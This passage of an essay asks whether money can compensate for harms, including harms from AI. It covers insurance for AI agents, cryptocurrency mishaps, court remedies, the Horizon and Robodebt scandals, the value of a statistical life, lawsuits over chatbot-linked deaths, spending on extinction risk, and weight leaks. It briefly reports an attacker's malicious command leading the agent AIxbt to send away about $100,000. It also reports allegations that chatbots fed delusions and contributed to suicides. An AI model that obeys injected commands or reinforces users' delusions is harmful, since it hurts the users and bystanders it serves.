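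Suppose instead that the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers. Andy gets his fee back and files a claim, and the underwriter pays his loss up to the policy limit. If the limit is at least $10, he loses only the $0.20 premium. The underwriter keeps the $1 of collateral, so it loses $8.80 after counting the premium. It would break even if about one such job in 45 failed. If Andy declines the cover or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy accepts all the risk.

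The standard's procedure for unwinding a job applies only until the agent receives the user's money, after which the remedy is a payment.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, in which the average chance of failure was 15%. They did not try to match real failure rates, so the results show how the parts of the scheme interact, not how well it would work in practice. When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and charged only its expected losses, users insured 44.6% of jobs. Their average loss was 61% lower than without insurance, but the underwriter lost money. Adding 10% to the premiums made it profitable. Doubling the original premiums reduced the share of insured jobs to 12.6%, and users' average loss was then 24% lower than without insurance.

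Users in the simulation did best when the underwriter was incompetent. In a run where it failed to recognise any of the risk, the pricing formula set every premium at zero. Users took up the cover, and the underwriter finished with a deficit of 67,483, compared with 1,412 when it judged risks perfectly. Losses to users fell by up to 91% in this part of the experiment. But the simulation treats every insured user as fully repaid even after the underwriter has run out of money, which would be impossible for a real underwriter. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that an underwriter who underestimates risk becomes insolvent and that its guarantee then loses credibility. They see the main obstacle as estimating the risks, which they consider harder than moving the money.

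An underwriter also has to agree with the user about what counts as a covered failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends safety standards for agents, partly because insurers would know from certification which controls to check. It also notes that a lapse in compliance could give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens in cyber insurance. A user who pays the premium might therefore go uncompensated because someone else let a certificate lapse.

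The standard works best for losses that already have a price, such as an unauthorised transfer or a bad trade. Hua and colleagues list defamation, biased outputs, loss of privacy and psychological harm among the failures with no agreed monetary measure. They suggest looking for measurable proxies that a contract could refer to. An underwriter could use a proxy to decide how much to pay, but it would not establish that the payment fully compensated the victim.

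### Agents that use cryptocurrency

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that some agents will be out of reach of the usual remedies. A bank can often stop or reverse a payment, and it has to know who its customers are. But if an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address on a blockchain, nobody can undo the transfer. The address also might not identify its owner, so the sender may have nobody to sue.

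In a 2026 revision of their paper, Marino and Juels describe some early accidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after the attacker slipped it a malicious command. Marino and Juels propose limits on what agents can spend, wallets that require a human signature, and transactions that remain reversible. Spending limits and human signatures would make errors smaller or rarer, but only reversible transactions would allow anyone to undo them.

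They concede that the obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Users can lose their anonymity when they change cryptocurrency into ordinary money at an exchange that checks identities. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. Ethereum, the blockchain on which ether circulates, has been rolled back at least once, but not after the Bybit theft, despite its size.

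These arguments rule out reversal and restitution in many cases, but an insurer could still compensate the owner of Lobstar Wilde. Blockchains can even make compensation more reliable. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Hua and colleagues allow for collateral and payouts to move over a blockchain, where a provider could not take its collateral back after a failure. Someone would still have to certify that the failure happened.

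Marino and Juels also describe a harder case, in which an agent told to increase its holdings sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The victims might never find out who was running the agent, so they would need their own insurance or a public fund. In most cases nobody could remove the contract from the blockchain, and it could keep attracting victims after the creator had shut down the agent. An insurer could repay all the losses so far and still not know the final total.

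## When does money fail to make good even a financial error?

US judges often have to predict, long before a trial, whether money will repair a loss. Someone who expects a rival to harm them can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids the rival's conduct until the court decides the case. They must show that they will probably win, that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order, and that without one they would probably suffer irreparable harm. Harm is irreparable if a later award of money would not adequately remedy it. If money would be adequate, a judge will usually let the conduct continue and leave the injured party to collect damages afterwards.

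### Why courts rarely prevent a loss of money

Judge Walker's opinion in *Chazz Clevinger v. Advocacy Holdings, Inc* (2025) illustrates the strong presumption that damages can repair a financial loss. Advocacy Holdings runs an online platform through which its clients' supporters can contact legislators. It accused its former chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, of taking its customer list, starting two competing businesses and copying a forthcoming version of the platform, including its typing errors. A trial judge barred him from using the design but would not stop him from competing or approaching customers.

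The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the trial judge. Losing customers means losing revenue, and courts often calculate how much. Advocacy claimed that nobody could calculate its loss but gave no good reason. It also said that Clevinger had damaged its reputation by telling customers that it was closing. But there was no evidence that he had told anyone except the customers he was trying to win over, so the worst result was again lost customers. His contract described any breach as "irreparable harm", but Advocacy raised this clause too late for the court to consider it.

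The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the same view of a more dramatic loss, described in the Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When “irreparable harm” isn’t*. Twelve of the thirteen advisers at one office of a financial advisory firm, Choreo, left for a competitor, and clients with about $400 million in assets left too. The court cancelled an injunction against the former advisers. Such firms charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so a court can estimate the lost fees. At 1%, for instance, they would be about $4 million a year. Choreo also complained that the departures had destroyed its branch, but that had happened before the trial judge issued the injunction, and an injunction can only prevent future harm.

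Whether a harm is irreparable therefore depends much more on whether money could repair it than on the size of the loss. But the law can treat a harm as reparable even if the victim won't be made whole. Damages may take years to arrive, and in the United States the winner of a lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. Advocacy could recover all its lost revenue and still be worse off than if Clevinger had never worked there. Yet Walker quotes an older ruling that injuries "in terms of money, time and energy" are not enough for an injunction, however substantial they are.

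Walker recognises exceptions for losses that nobody can calculate and for losses large enough to threaten a company's survival. Courts often treat the disclosure of trade secrets as irreparable too. The survival exception exists because compensation can arrive too late. Knight Capital needed $400 million within days of its trading error. Without it, the company would have failed, and an award of the same amount two years later would have gone to its creditors. Advocacy could not use this exception because it had told the court that it was "performing better than ever".

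### Payers who cannot pay, or need not

Damages are also worthless if the defendant has no money. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), a group of investment funds had bought notes from a Mexican construction company that was running out of money and paying its other creditors first. The funds asked a judge to freeze the company's assets until the trial. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal judges have no power to do this in an ordinary claim for damages. A creditor may therefore be unable to stop a debtor from spending the money, even when it will clearly be gone by the time the creditor wins. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and an AI developer could be in that position after a large enough accident.

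Governments usually have the money but may not have to pay. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government for money only where Congress has allowed it. This rule affected who could recover what in the US Supreme Court case *Department of Education v. California* (2025).

In February 2025, the Department of Education began cancelling more than 100 grants for recruiting and training teachers. Eight states sued, and a trial judge temporarily ordered the department to keep paying the grants in those states. On 4 April, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority thought the judge probably lacked the power to issue it, because Congress has sent claims for money under government contracts to a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims.

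The majority also compared what each side stood to lose if the Court made the wrong decision at this early stage. The states had said they could afford to keep the programmes running, and if they won, they could sue for the money the department had withheld. The government said it was unlikely to recover grant money once it had paid it out. No grantee had promised to return the money, and the trial judge had not required a bond, which is a sum put up in advance to cover the other side's losses if an order turns out to be wrong.

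On this reasoning, only one side, the university or the government, could be made whole for losing the same money. Dollars are equally fungible whichever side holds them, so the difference came from the legal arrangements for getting them back. A bond could have removed much of that difference, as the collateral in Hua and colleagues' scheme for AI agents is meant to do.

The dissenting justices disputed both halves of the comparison. Justice Jackson pointed out that grantees generally claimed money for expenses they had already incurred, and that the department could monitor their withdrawals. About $65 million remained, and she saw no evidence that anyone had rushed to withdraw it in the 25 days since the trial judge's order. She also thought the government had legal means to recover improper payments. Justice Kagan wrote that the states had already had to cut back their training programmes.

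Kagan makes the more important point here, that if a university cancels this year's course because a grant has not arrived, the same sum in two years' time will pay for a different course with different students. The majority replied that the states would have caused any such harm themselves, since they could have kept the programmes open with other money. That is a fair reply to someone who has other money, but for anyone else, late payment is a poor substitute for payment on time.

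### Horizon and the money that was never missing

Britain's Post Office scandal began with errors in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, which the Post Office started installing in its branches in 1999. The errors sometimes made a branch appear to be short of cash when it wasn't. Nobody had lost any money at that stage, and if someone had corrected the figure, nobody would have needed compensation.

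The Post Office insisted that Horizon's figures were reliable and held postmasters, who ran its branches, liable for the shortfalls under their contracts, according to the first volume of the final report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Many postmasters made up the supposed losses with their own money. The Post Office suspended thousands and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to admit false accounting, because it was less likely than theft to lead to immediate imprisonment. After a conviction, the Post Office could ask a court to order the postmaster to repay the nonexistent shortfall, and anyone who failed to pay faced more time in prison. Some postmasters went bankrupt, and some moved away to escape their neighbours' hostility.

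The inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of their experiences, and ten of them had attempted it. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls, six of them by former postmasters. Williams lacked the medical evidence to decide whether Horizon had caused all these deaths, but he considers it "a real possibility".

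By 30 September 2026, the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000 each, and had settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) breaks down the £1,666 million paid by the end of July. The largest scheme, for people affected by false shortfalls, had paid £1,026 million, and two schemes for people with overturned convictions had paid a combined £387 million.

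Most of this money comes from taxpayers, because the government owns the Post Office. A parliamentary committee has urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

An earlier and smaller case, involving different software, makes it easy to separate the harm these payments can repair from the harm they cannot. Narinder Aujla ran a post office in Dudley that used Capture, a predecessor of Horizon. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes how he balanced the books with his own money while the discrepancies were small. When they grew, a helpline told him to carry them over to the following week, and the total increased each time he did. Auditors eventually told him that £10,000 was missing. He spent four months in prison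 for theft and then paid the Post Office £10,000 in instalments.

The commission has asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider Aujla's conviction, which still stands. If the court quashes it, the government could repay the £10,000 with interest, which would fully repair that part of his loss. An accountant could estimate what he would have earned if he had kept his branch. But money cannot replace his four months in prison or the years in which his neighbours may have thought he was a thief.

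Officials still have to decide how much to pay for such things. The government promised Horizon's victims "full and fair" redress, which the inquiry recommended defining as what a civil court would award at the top end of the appropriate range, with freedom to depart from the usual rules where fairness demands it. This definition is sensible because officials can look up what courts have awarded, but it compares a claimant's award with other people's awards. Whether claimants have been made whole depends on how their lives now compare with the lives they would have had if nobody had accused them, so a payment can be full and fair in the inquiry's sense and still leave them much worse off.

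Victims' accounts suggest that money often fails to make good a financial error. One postmaster told the Horizon inquiry that the impact had been "immeasurable", and described a breakdown, heavy drinking, several suicide attempts and two admissions to a mental health institution. Others described losing their standing in places where everyone knew them. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails* states that compensation from state schemes in general "can never fully undo the harm". For Horizon's victims, it may not make up for the harm either.

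Postmasters also lack things other than money. The inquiry called for a restorative justice programme, in which those who caused the harm meet the people they affected, take responsibility and work with them to make amends. The government's programme is now running. Police are also investigating, and Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they have interviewed 12 suspects under caution. Gaus separates repaying a harm from righting a wrong, so on that view it makes sense for a fully paid postmaster to want both restorative justice and a police investigation.

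Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the claims process has been slow and adversarial and has prolonged the victims' suffering. He adds that legal costs and repayments to litigation funders took a significant part of their settlements. According to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026), lawyers' fees for running the schemes had reached £126.1 million, excluding the claimants' own lawyers. In one of the schemes for overturned convictions, these fees were 26% of the redress paid.

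Many claimants took a fixed offer of £75,000 to avoid a full assessment. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that from November 2026, those who think this undervalued their claims can ask for a review. The government has opened a scheme for relatives who suffered serious harm of their own, but does not expect to begin processing their claims until early 2027. Some postmasters died before a court quashed their convictions, and others died before their claims were settled.

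Horizon was a miscarriage of justice, but it also shows how a financial error can lead to harm that isn't financial. The software produced a wrong number, and people who knew or should have known better used it to prosecute the innocent. The errors alone would have done little damage, and the inquiry blames the Post Office and Fujitsu for what followed. But people keep accounts in order to act on them, and a false balance can also lead a bank to refuse a mortgage or an employer to dismiss a cashier. The mistyped $10,000 was easy to repair partly because nobody accused the company's bookkeeper of stealing it.

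Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people in a similar way without any software fault. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government often just divided their annual income by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits. The government would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and demand some of the benefits back.

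In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. It could calculate the refunds from its own records. But no refund could repair the deaths that two mothers described to a royal commission, which reported in 2023. Their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

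### When everyone loses at once

So far, someone has always been able to pay, even if the payment was not enough. That depends on most people escaping the loss. Imagine an island where 100 people have 10 units of goods each, and one of them loses everything in a fire. If the islanders share what is left equally, everyone has 9.9. Alternatively, the other 99 could each give the victim slightly more than 0.1, which would restore the victim to the full 10. The 10 burnt units are still gone, but the loss is spread so thinly that hardly anyone notices it.

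The cost of full compensation rises faster than the number of victims, because each new victim also leaves one fewer person to pay.

| People who lose everything | Units each of the others must give to restore them fully | Units each of the others has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 8.89 |
| 25 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 0 |
| More than 50 | Impossible | – |

Now suppose a storm destroys half of everyone's goods. The island has 500 units left, or 5 each. One islander can get back to 10 only if others give up 5 units, so transfers could restore at most 50 people, and doing so would leave the other 50 with nothing. If an extra unit does more good for someone who has less, any transfer away from equal shares does more harm than good.

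Printing money would not help either, because a dollar is useful only if there is something to buy with it. Suppose the islanders used to spend $1,000 a year on their 1,000 units, at $1 each. After the storm, their government prints an extra $10 for each of them. They now have $2,000 to spend on 500 units, so the price would rise to about $4 and each of them would still get 5 units.

The islanders could still get help from outside, for instance from another island that had insured them or was willing to lend. They would have to repay a loan, but it would let them spread the loss over many years.

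The financial crisis of 2008 combined both kinds of loss. Some people's losses were other people's gains, as when falling house prices made owners poorer but let later buyers pay less. Transfers also protected insured bank depositors, none of whom lost any insured money. Bank failures left the FDIC's insurance fund with a deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009, but the FDIC collected three years of premiums, about $45 billion, in advance from the surviving banks. Those banks could pay because their own losses had not ruined them and they expected to earn more in future.

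But the crisis also left millions of people without work, and nobody gained the goods and services they would have produced, because these were never made. *How Bad Was It?*, a 2013 paper by Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares US output with its trend before the crisis and estimates the loss at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or $50,000 to $120,000 for every US household. Even the lower figure is about 13,000 times what Knight Capital lost.

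The range is wide because the estimate depends on how long output stays below the old trend. It may also be too high, since the boom before the crisis may have pushed output above what the economy could sustain. But suppose the lower figure is right and the government had decided to pay every household $50,000 in compensation. It would have had to raise the money from the same households, now or later, or borrow it abroad and have them repay it. This could have fully compensated some households, but not the country as a whole.

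Unlike a storm, a recession leaves workers and factories available, so if the government gives people money to spend, some of the unemployed may get their jobs back. Payments can keep the loss from growing, which is a good reason to make them quickly, but they cannot recover what those workers would have produced in the months they had already spent unemployed.

### The five conditions of compensation

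The mistyped $10,000 was easy to make good because it met five conditions, each of which fails in at least one of the harder cases. Payment may still help a lot when a condition fails, but it will not fully compensate everyone.

1. **A living recipient:** someone must be alive to receive the money and benefit from it, unlike the postmasters who died before anyone had settled their claims.
2. **A finite sufficient sum:** some amount of money must be enough to leave the victim no worse off, which may not be true of someone who went to prison for a theft that never happened.
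3. **A loss that has stopped growing:** the harm must have ended, or any payment will cover only part of it, as it did for postmasters whose distress continued through years of argument over their claims.
4. **A payer with means outside the loss:** whoever pays must have resources that the same event has not destroyed, as the surviving banks did in 2009 and the islanders did not after the storm.
5. **Working institutions to enforce payment:** a court, regulator or public scheme must be able to make the payer pay in time for the money to be useful, which the funds in *Grupo Mexicano* could not count on.

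## Can money compensate for deaths caused by AI?

A person who has died cannot receive money, so the first of the five conditions fails for the victim of any fatal accident. A court may still order a careless driver to pay the victim's family for what they have lost, and a government may decide in advance how much to spend on a crash barrier that will save somebody, though nobody knows whom. People call both sums "the value of a life", but neither restores the position of the person who dies.

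### Who receives damages for a death

English judges once refused to award anything for a death itself. In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned and injured a woman, who died about a month later. Her husband could recover for the loss of her company only until she died. Parliament changed the rule in 1846, and US states passed similar laws.

Modern wrongful-death claims compensate survivors, usually the spouse, children or parents. They cover the income and household work that the dead person would have provided, and often lost companionship. A separate "survival" claim, which passes to the estate, covers what the dead person could have sued for while alive, such as medical bills and, in many US states, pain before death. A few states also award damages for lost years of life, but heirs collect those too.

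The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund is a well-documented example. After the 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to keep them in business and created a government fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Anyone who joined gave up the right to sue (Sebok, 2004, *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, awards covered economic losses, such as future earnings, and noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. The fund deducted life insurance and similar payments from awards, which had no cap.

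The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund paid an average of $2,082,128 for a death, according to a law firm's guide, *What's the Average VCF Compensation for Victims of 9/11?* Its rules set presumed noneconomic losses at $250,000 for each person killed, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent. Most of the variation therefore came from age, earnings and insurance, and a young bond trader's family could receive several times as much as an elderly cleaner's. Some firefighters' and police officers' families asked why they were not entitled to more than office workers' families. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, said equal payments might have caused less controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success*.

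Unequal awards look offensive if they measure what the dead were worth. They are easier to defend as compensation for survivors, because a family that has lost a larger income needs more money to replace it. But officials chose the flat $250,000 without trying to find out what sum would have left a particular widow as well off as before, and there may have been no such sum.

### The value of a statistical life

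Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call the $13 million the value of a statistical life, because it is the price of preventing one death when nobody knows whose it would be.

US agencies use different figures for the value of preventing one death. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) writes that agencies routinely use about $10 million or more. At $13.7 million, a crash barrier that costs $5 million and should prevent one death is well worth building.

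Each of the 100,000 people is trading a little money against a tiny risk of death, and none has offered to die for $13 million. The amount of money they would trade per unit of risk changes as the risk grows. Suppose someone has $1 million, including future earnings, and no heirs. Their utility is 14 − 1/W while they are alive, where W is their wealth in millions of dollars, and zero when they are dead. At W = 1, their utility is 13, and small changes in wealth change it at a rate of 1 per $1 million. A 1-in-100,000 risk of death therefore lowers their expected utility by as much as losing $130 would.

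For a risk of any size p, the most they would pay to remove it is R, and the least they would accept to take it on is M:

14 − 1/(1 − R) = 13(1 − p)

(1 − p)(14 − 1/(1 + M)) = 13

| Risk of death | $13 million × the risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $115,000 | $151,000 |
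| 1 in 20 | $650,000 | $394,000 | $2.17 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $565,000 | No sum suffices |
| Certain death | $13 million | $929,000 | No sum suffices |

The three columns of money show nearly the same amounts for tiny risks, which is why the method works well for crash barriers, but the amounts diverge as the risk grows. This utility function, like the one for the lost friendship, is invented and has a ceiling. Even unlimited wealth would only raise the person's utility to 14, so they would not accept a risk above 1 in 14 for any sum.

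### Broome's objection

In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), the philosopher and economist John Broome argued that a government cannot learn what a death costs from the payments people accept for small risks. In a rough version of his argument, a project would bring 100,000 people benefits worth $20 million and would certainly kill exactly one of them. If nobody knows who will die, each person would accept about $130 for the risk, or $13 million in all, which is less than the benefits, so the project passes. If somebody then discovers that the victim will be Ms Green, the project fails because she would refuse any sum.

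The project would kill one person whether or not anyone knew her name beforehand. Broome thought it wrong for a government to approve the project just because her name was unknown, especially since the government could be sure she would refuse once identified. He was attacking a method of pricing deaths, and he doubted there was a good replacement. His argument does not imply that society should spend everything it has on safety.

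Several economists, including James Buchanan, Roger Faith and Michael Jones-Lee, replied in 1979 that a choice should be judged by what people know when they make it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses may wish they had kept the money, but the purchase could still have been sensible. Similarly, each of the 100,000 could sensibly accept a tiny risk in exchange for a share of the benefits. A rule against every project that will almost certainly kill someone would also forbid motorways and large bridges, which most people want.

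There is another reason to doubt that full knowledge always gives the right answer. If everyone knew that a crash barrier would save Ms Green, and she had the wealth and preferences in the table, she would pay at most $929,000 for it. If no one knew whom it would save, the 100,000 people would together pay $13 million. Knowing who would die or be saved would make dangerous projects impossible to justify and safety measures much harder to justify.

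I think the replies successfully defend using these values to plan safety spending, but they don't show that the money compensates the people who die. When the project kills Ms Green, she has received $130, and the rest of the $13 million has gone to people who are still alive. Her agreement to the gamble may mean that nobody has wronged her, but it doesn't leave her as well off as before.

### Pay for dangerous work

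Many people accept extra pay for dangerous jobs, and economists get much of their evidence about the value of a statistical life from wages. A logger who takes an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for another $1,300 implicitly values a statistical life at $13 million. People who drive across town to save $20 also accept a small risk of death for money. These choices are a good objection to the claim that life and money cannot be compared at all.

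But the logger will probably live to spend his wages. They compensate him for bearing a risk, and he can decide whether they are high enough. It doesn't follow that he would take a job that was certain to kill him for $13 million. The wage is also weaker evidence of what he wants if he doesn't know how dangerous the work is or can't find anything safer. A bystander killed by someone using an AI system has not agreed to the risk or been paid for it.

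### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

The first AI deaths to reach the courts in large numbers are individual ones. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional or real people, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III killed himself. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the company, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The terms were not immediately available. A campaigner for children's safety welcomed "some small measure of justice" for the families (*Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Her phrase fits the distinction between righting a wrong and making someone whole.

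OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces many more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, defective design and negligence. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated their case with 12 others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These complaints allege a wide range of harms, not all involving deaths. As of early December 2026, none of the death cases against OpenAI appeared to have reached a verdict or an announced settlement.

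An estate can sue over a death that AI allegedly contributed to, but the person who died cannot receive the damages. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court, both with wrongful-death and survival claims, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. OpenAI objected that the two suits could produce a double recovery. The federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let Soelberg's estate continue its case in April 2026 because whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death and whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide are different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). If both estates win, OpenAI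 will pay for both deaths.

Damages for lost income are especially inadequate for a child's death, because few parents depend on a child's earnings. Mathias Habib was 15 when he killed himself in April 2026. His parents are suing OpenAI for damages, but they also want it to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The restriction could protect other children directly, while damages do so only by giving companies a financial reason to prevent deaths.

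Compensating the person who died fails two of the conditions, because the recipient is not alive and no sum would be enough. Parents and spouses can receive money, but perhaps no sum is enough for them either, and their loss may keep growing while they wait for a trial. The other two conditions mostly hold, because OpenAI could afford many awards the size of those made after September 11th, and courts can make it pay if the families prove their claims.

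### An attack that kills many people

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had been talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned her account but had not told the police, according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Victims' families, survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence in California. Pupils and staff who witnessed the shootings filed 30 of the suits in September. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, while a company executive said it would "continue to engage in good faith".

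No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, except for passages such as tactical advice on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The witnesses' suits show that the claims after an attack can greatly outnumber the deaths.

If an AI system helped somebody kill many more people, for instance by designing a pathogen, compensation at the average September 11th award would come to about $21 billion for 10,000 deaths and $2.1 trillion for a million. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which is enough for about 24 deaths at that rate. The biggest developers could add a lot of their own money, but the same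 article warns that a major incident could overwhelm their finances.

A government could fund the compensation, as Congress did after the 2001 attacks, which left nearly all US taxpayers unharmed. It could probably raise $2.1 trillion, since the US economy produces about $29 trillion a year. But if the pathogen killed a tenth of Americans, awards of the same size would total about $71 trillion, and the bereaved would have to pay most of it to one another through their taxes. If everyone in a household died, there might be no close relative to claim an award.

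The loss might also keep growing. Even after September 11th, people who had breathed the dust kept falling ill for years, and the fund had no category for cancer until 2012. The Department of Justice's *James Zadroga 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund Reauthorization Act* (2016) records that Congress extended the scheme again in 2015 for people harmed in the attacks, the rescue or the removal of debris. A contagious disease could add victims much faster than any fund could assess existing claims.

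An attack on this scale could therefore leave all five conditions unmet. Two fail whenever anyone dies, because the dead cannot receive money and no sum is enough to compensate them. The other three depend on whether the killing has stopped, how much of the economy survives, and whether courts and governments still work.

### Valuing human extinction in money

If an AI system killed everyone, no sum would be enough compensation, and nobody would be left to pay it, receive it or enforce payment. Economists can still ask what people would give up beforehand to make extinction less likely, as Jones has done in two papers.

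In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers a question similar to that of pay for dangerous work. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asks how large a risk people should accept. He finds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. One reason is that people would then be risking their lives for more years of life, and extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* allows for a pause to work on safety and for some growth without advanced AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting high risks because people would have less to gain from taking them.

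In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts by reasoning that if a life is worth $10 million, a person would be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

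Jones writes the risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In Jones's main case, there is a one-time 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would halve the removable part. He also assumes that people place no value on future generations.

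The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
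| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5 |

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The best level would also be zero in the main case if spending were a fifth as effective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

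Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so I would not put much weight on 15.8% or 8.1%. It is easier to accept the more modest conclusion that large spending could be justified for the sake of people already alive. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

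Broome's objection has less force here than against the project that kills Ms Green. That project is certain to kill someone, even if nobody knows who, whereas a 1% risk of extinction leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies. Scaling up from tiny risks is a more serious difficulty. The person in the earlier table would pay $115,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, not the $130,000 that scaling up would suggest. Jones's full model allows for this, because each further cut in consumption reduces utility by more than the last.

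Jones's figures are budgets for prevention and include no compensation if prevention fails. In his main case, a 0.67% chance of extinction would remain after ten years of the recommended spending. If extinction happened, nobody would be alive to receive the $10 million at which he valued each life.

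## Can money make good the leak of model weights or hazardous knowledge?

A stranger who returns a misdirected $10,000 no longer has the money, but someone who copies a company's model weights can hand back a copy and still have the weights. The company has its weights throughout, but after the leak it is no longer their only holder, and getting a copy back does not change that.

Copying also costs almost nothing. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023, has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Reversing a leak would mean deleting every copy, including hidden ones, and no one could ever be sure of having found them all.

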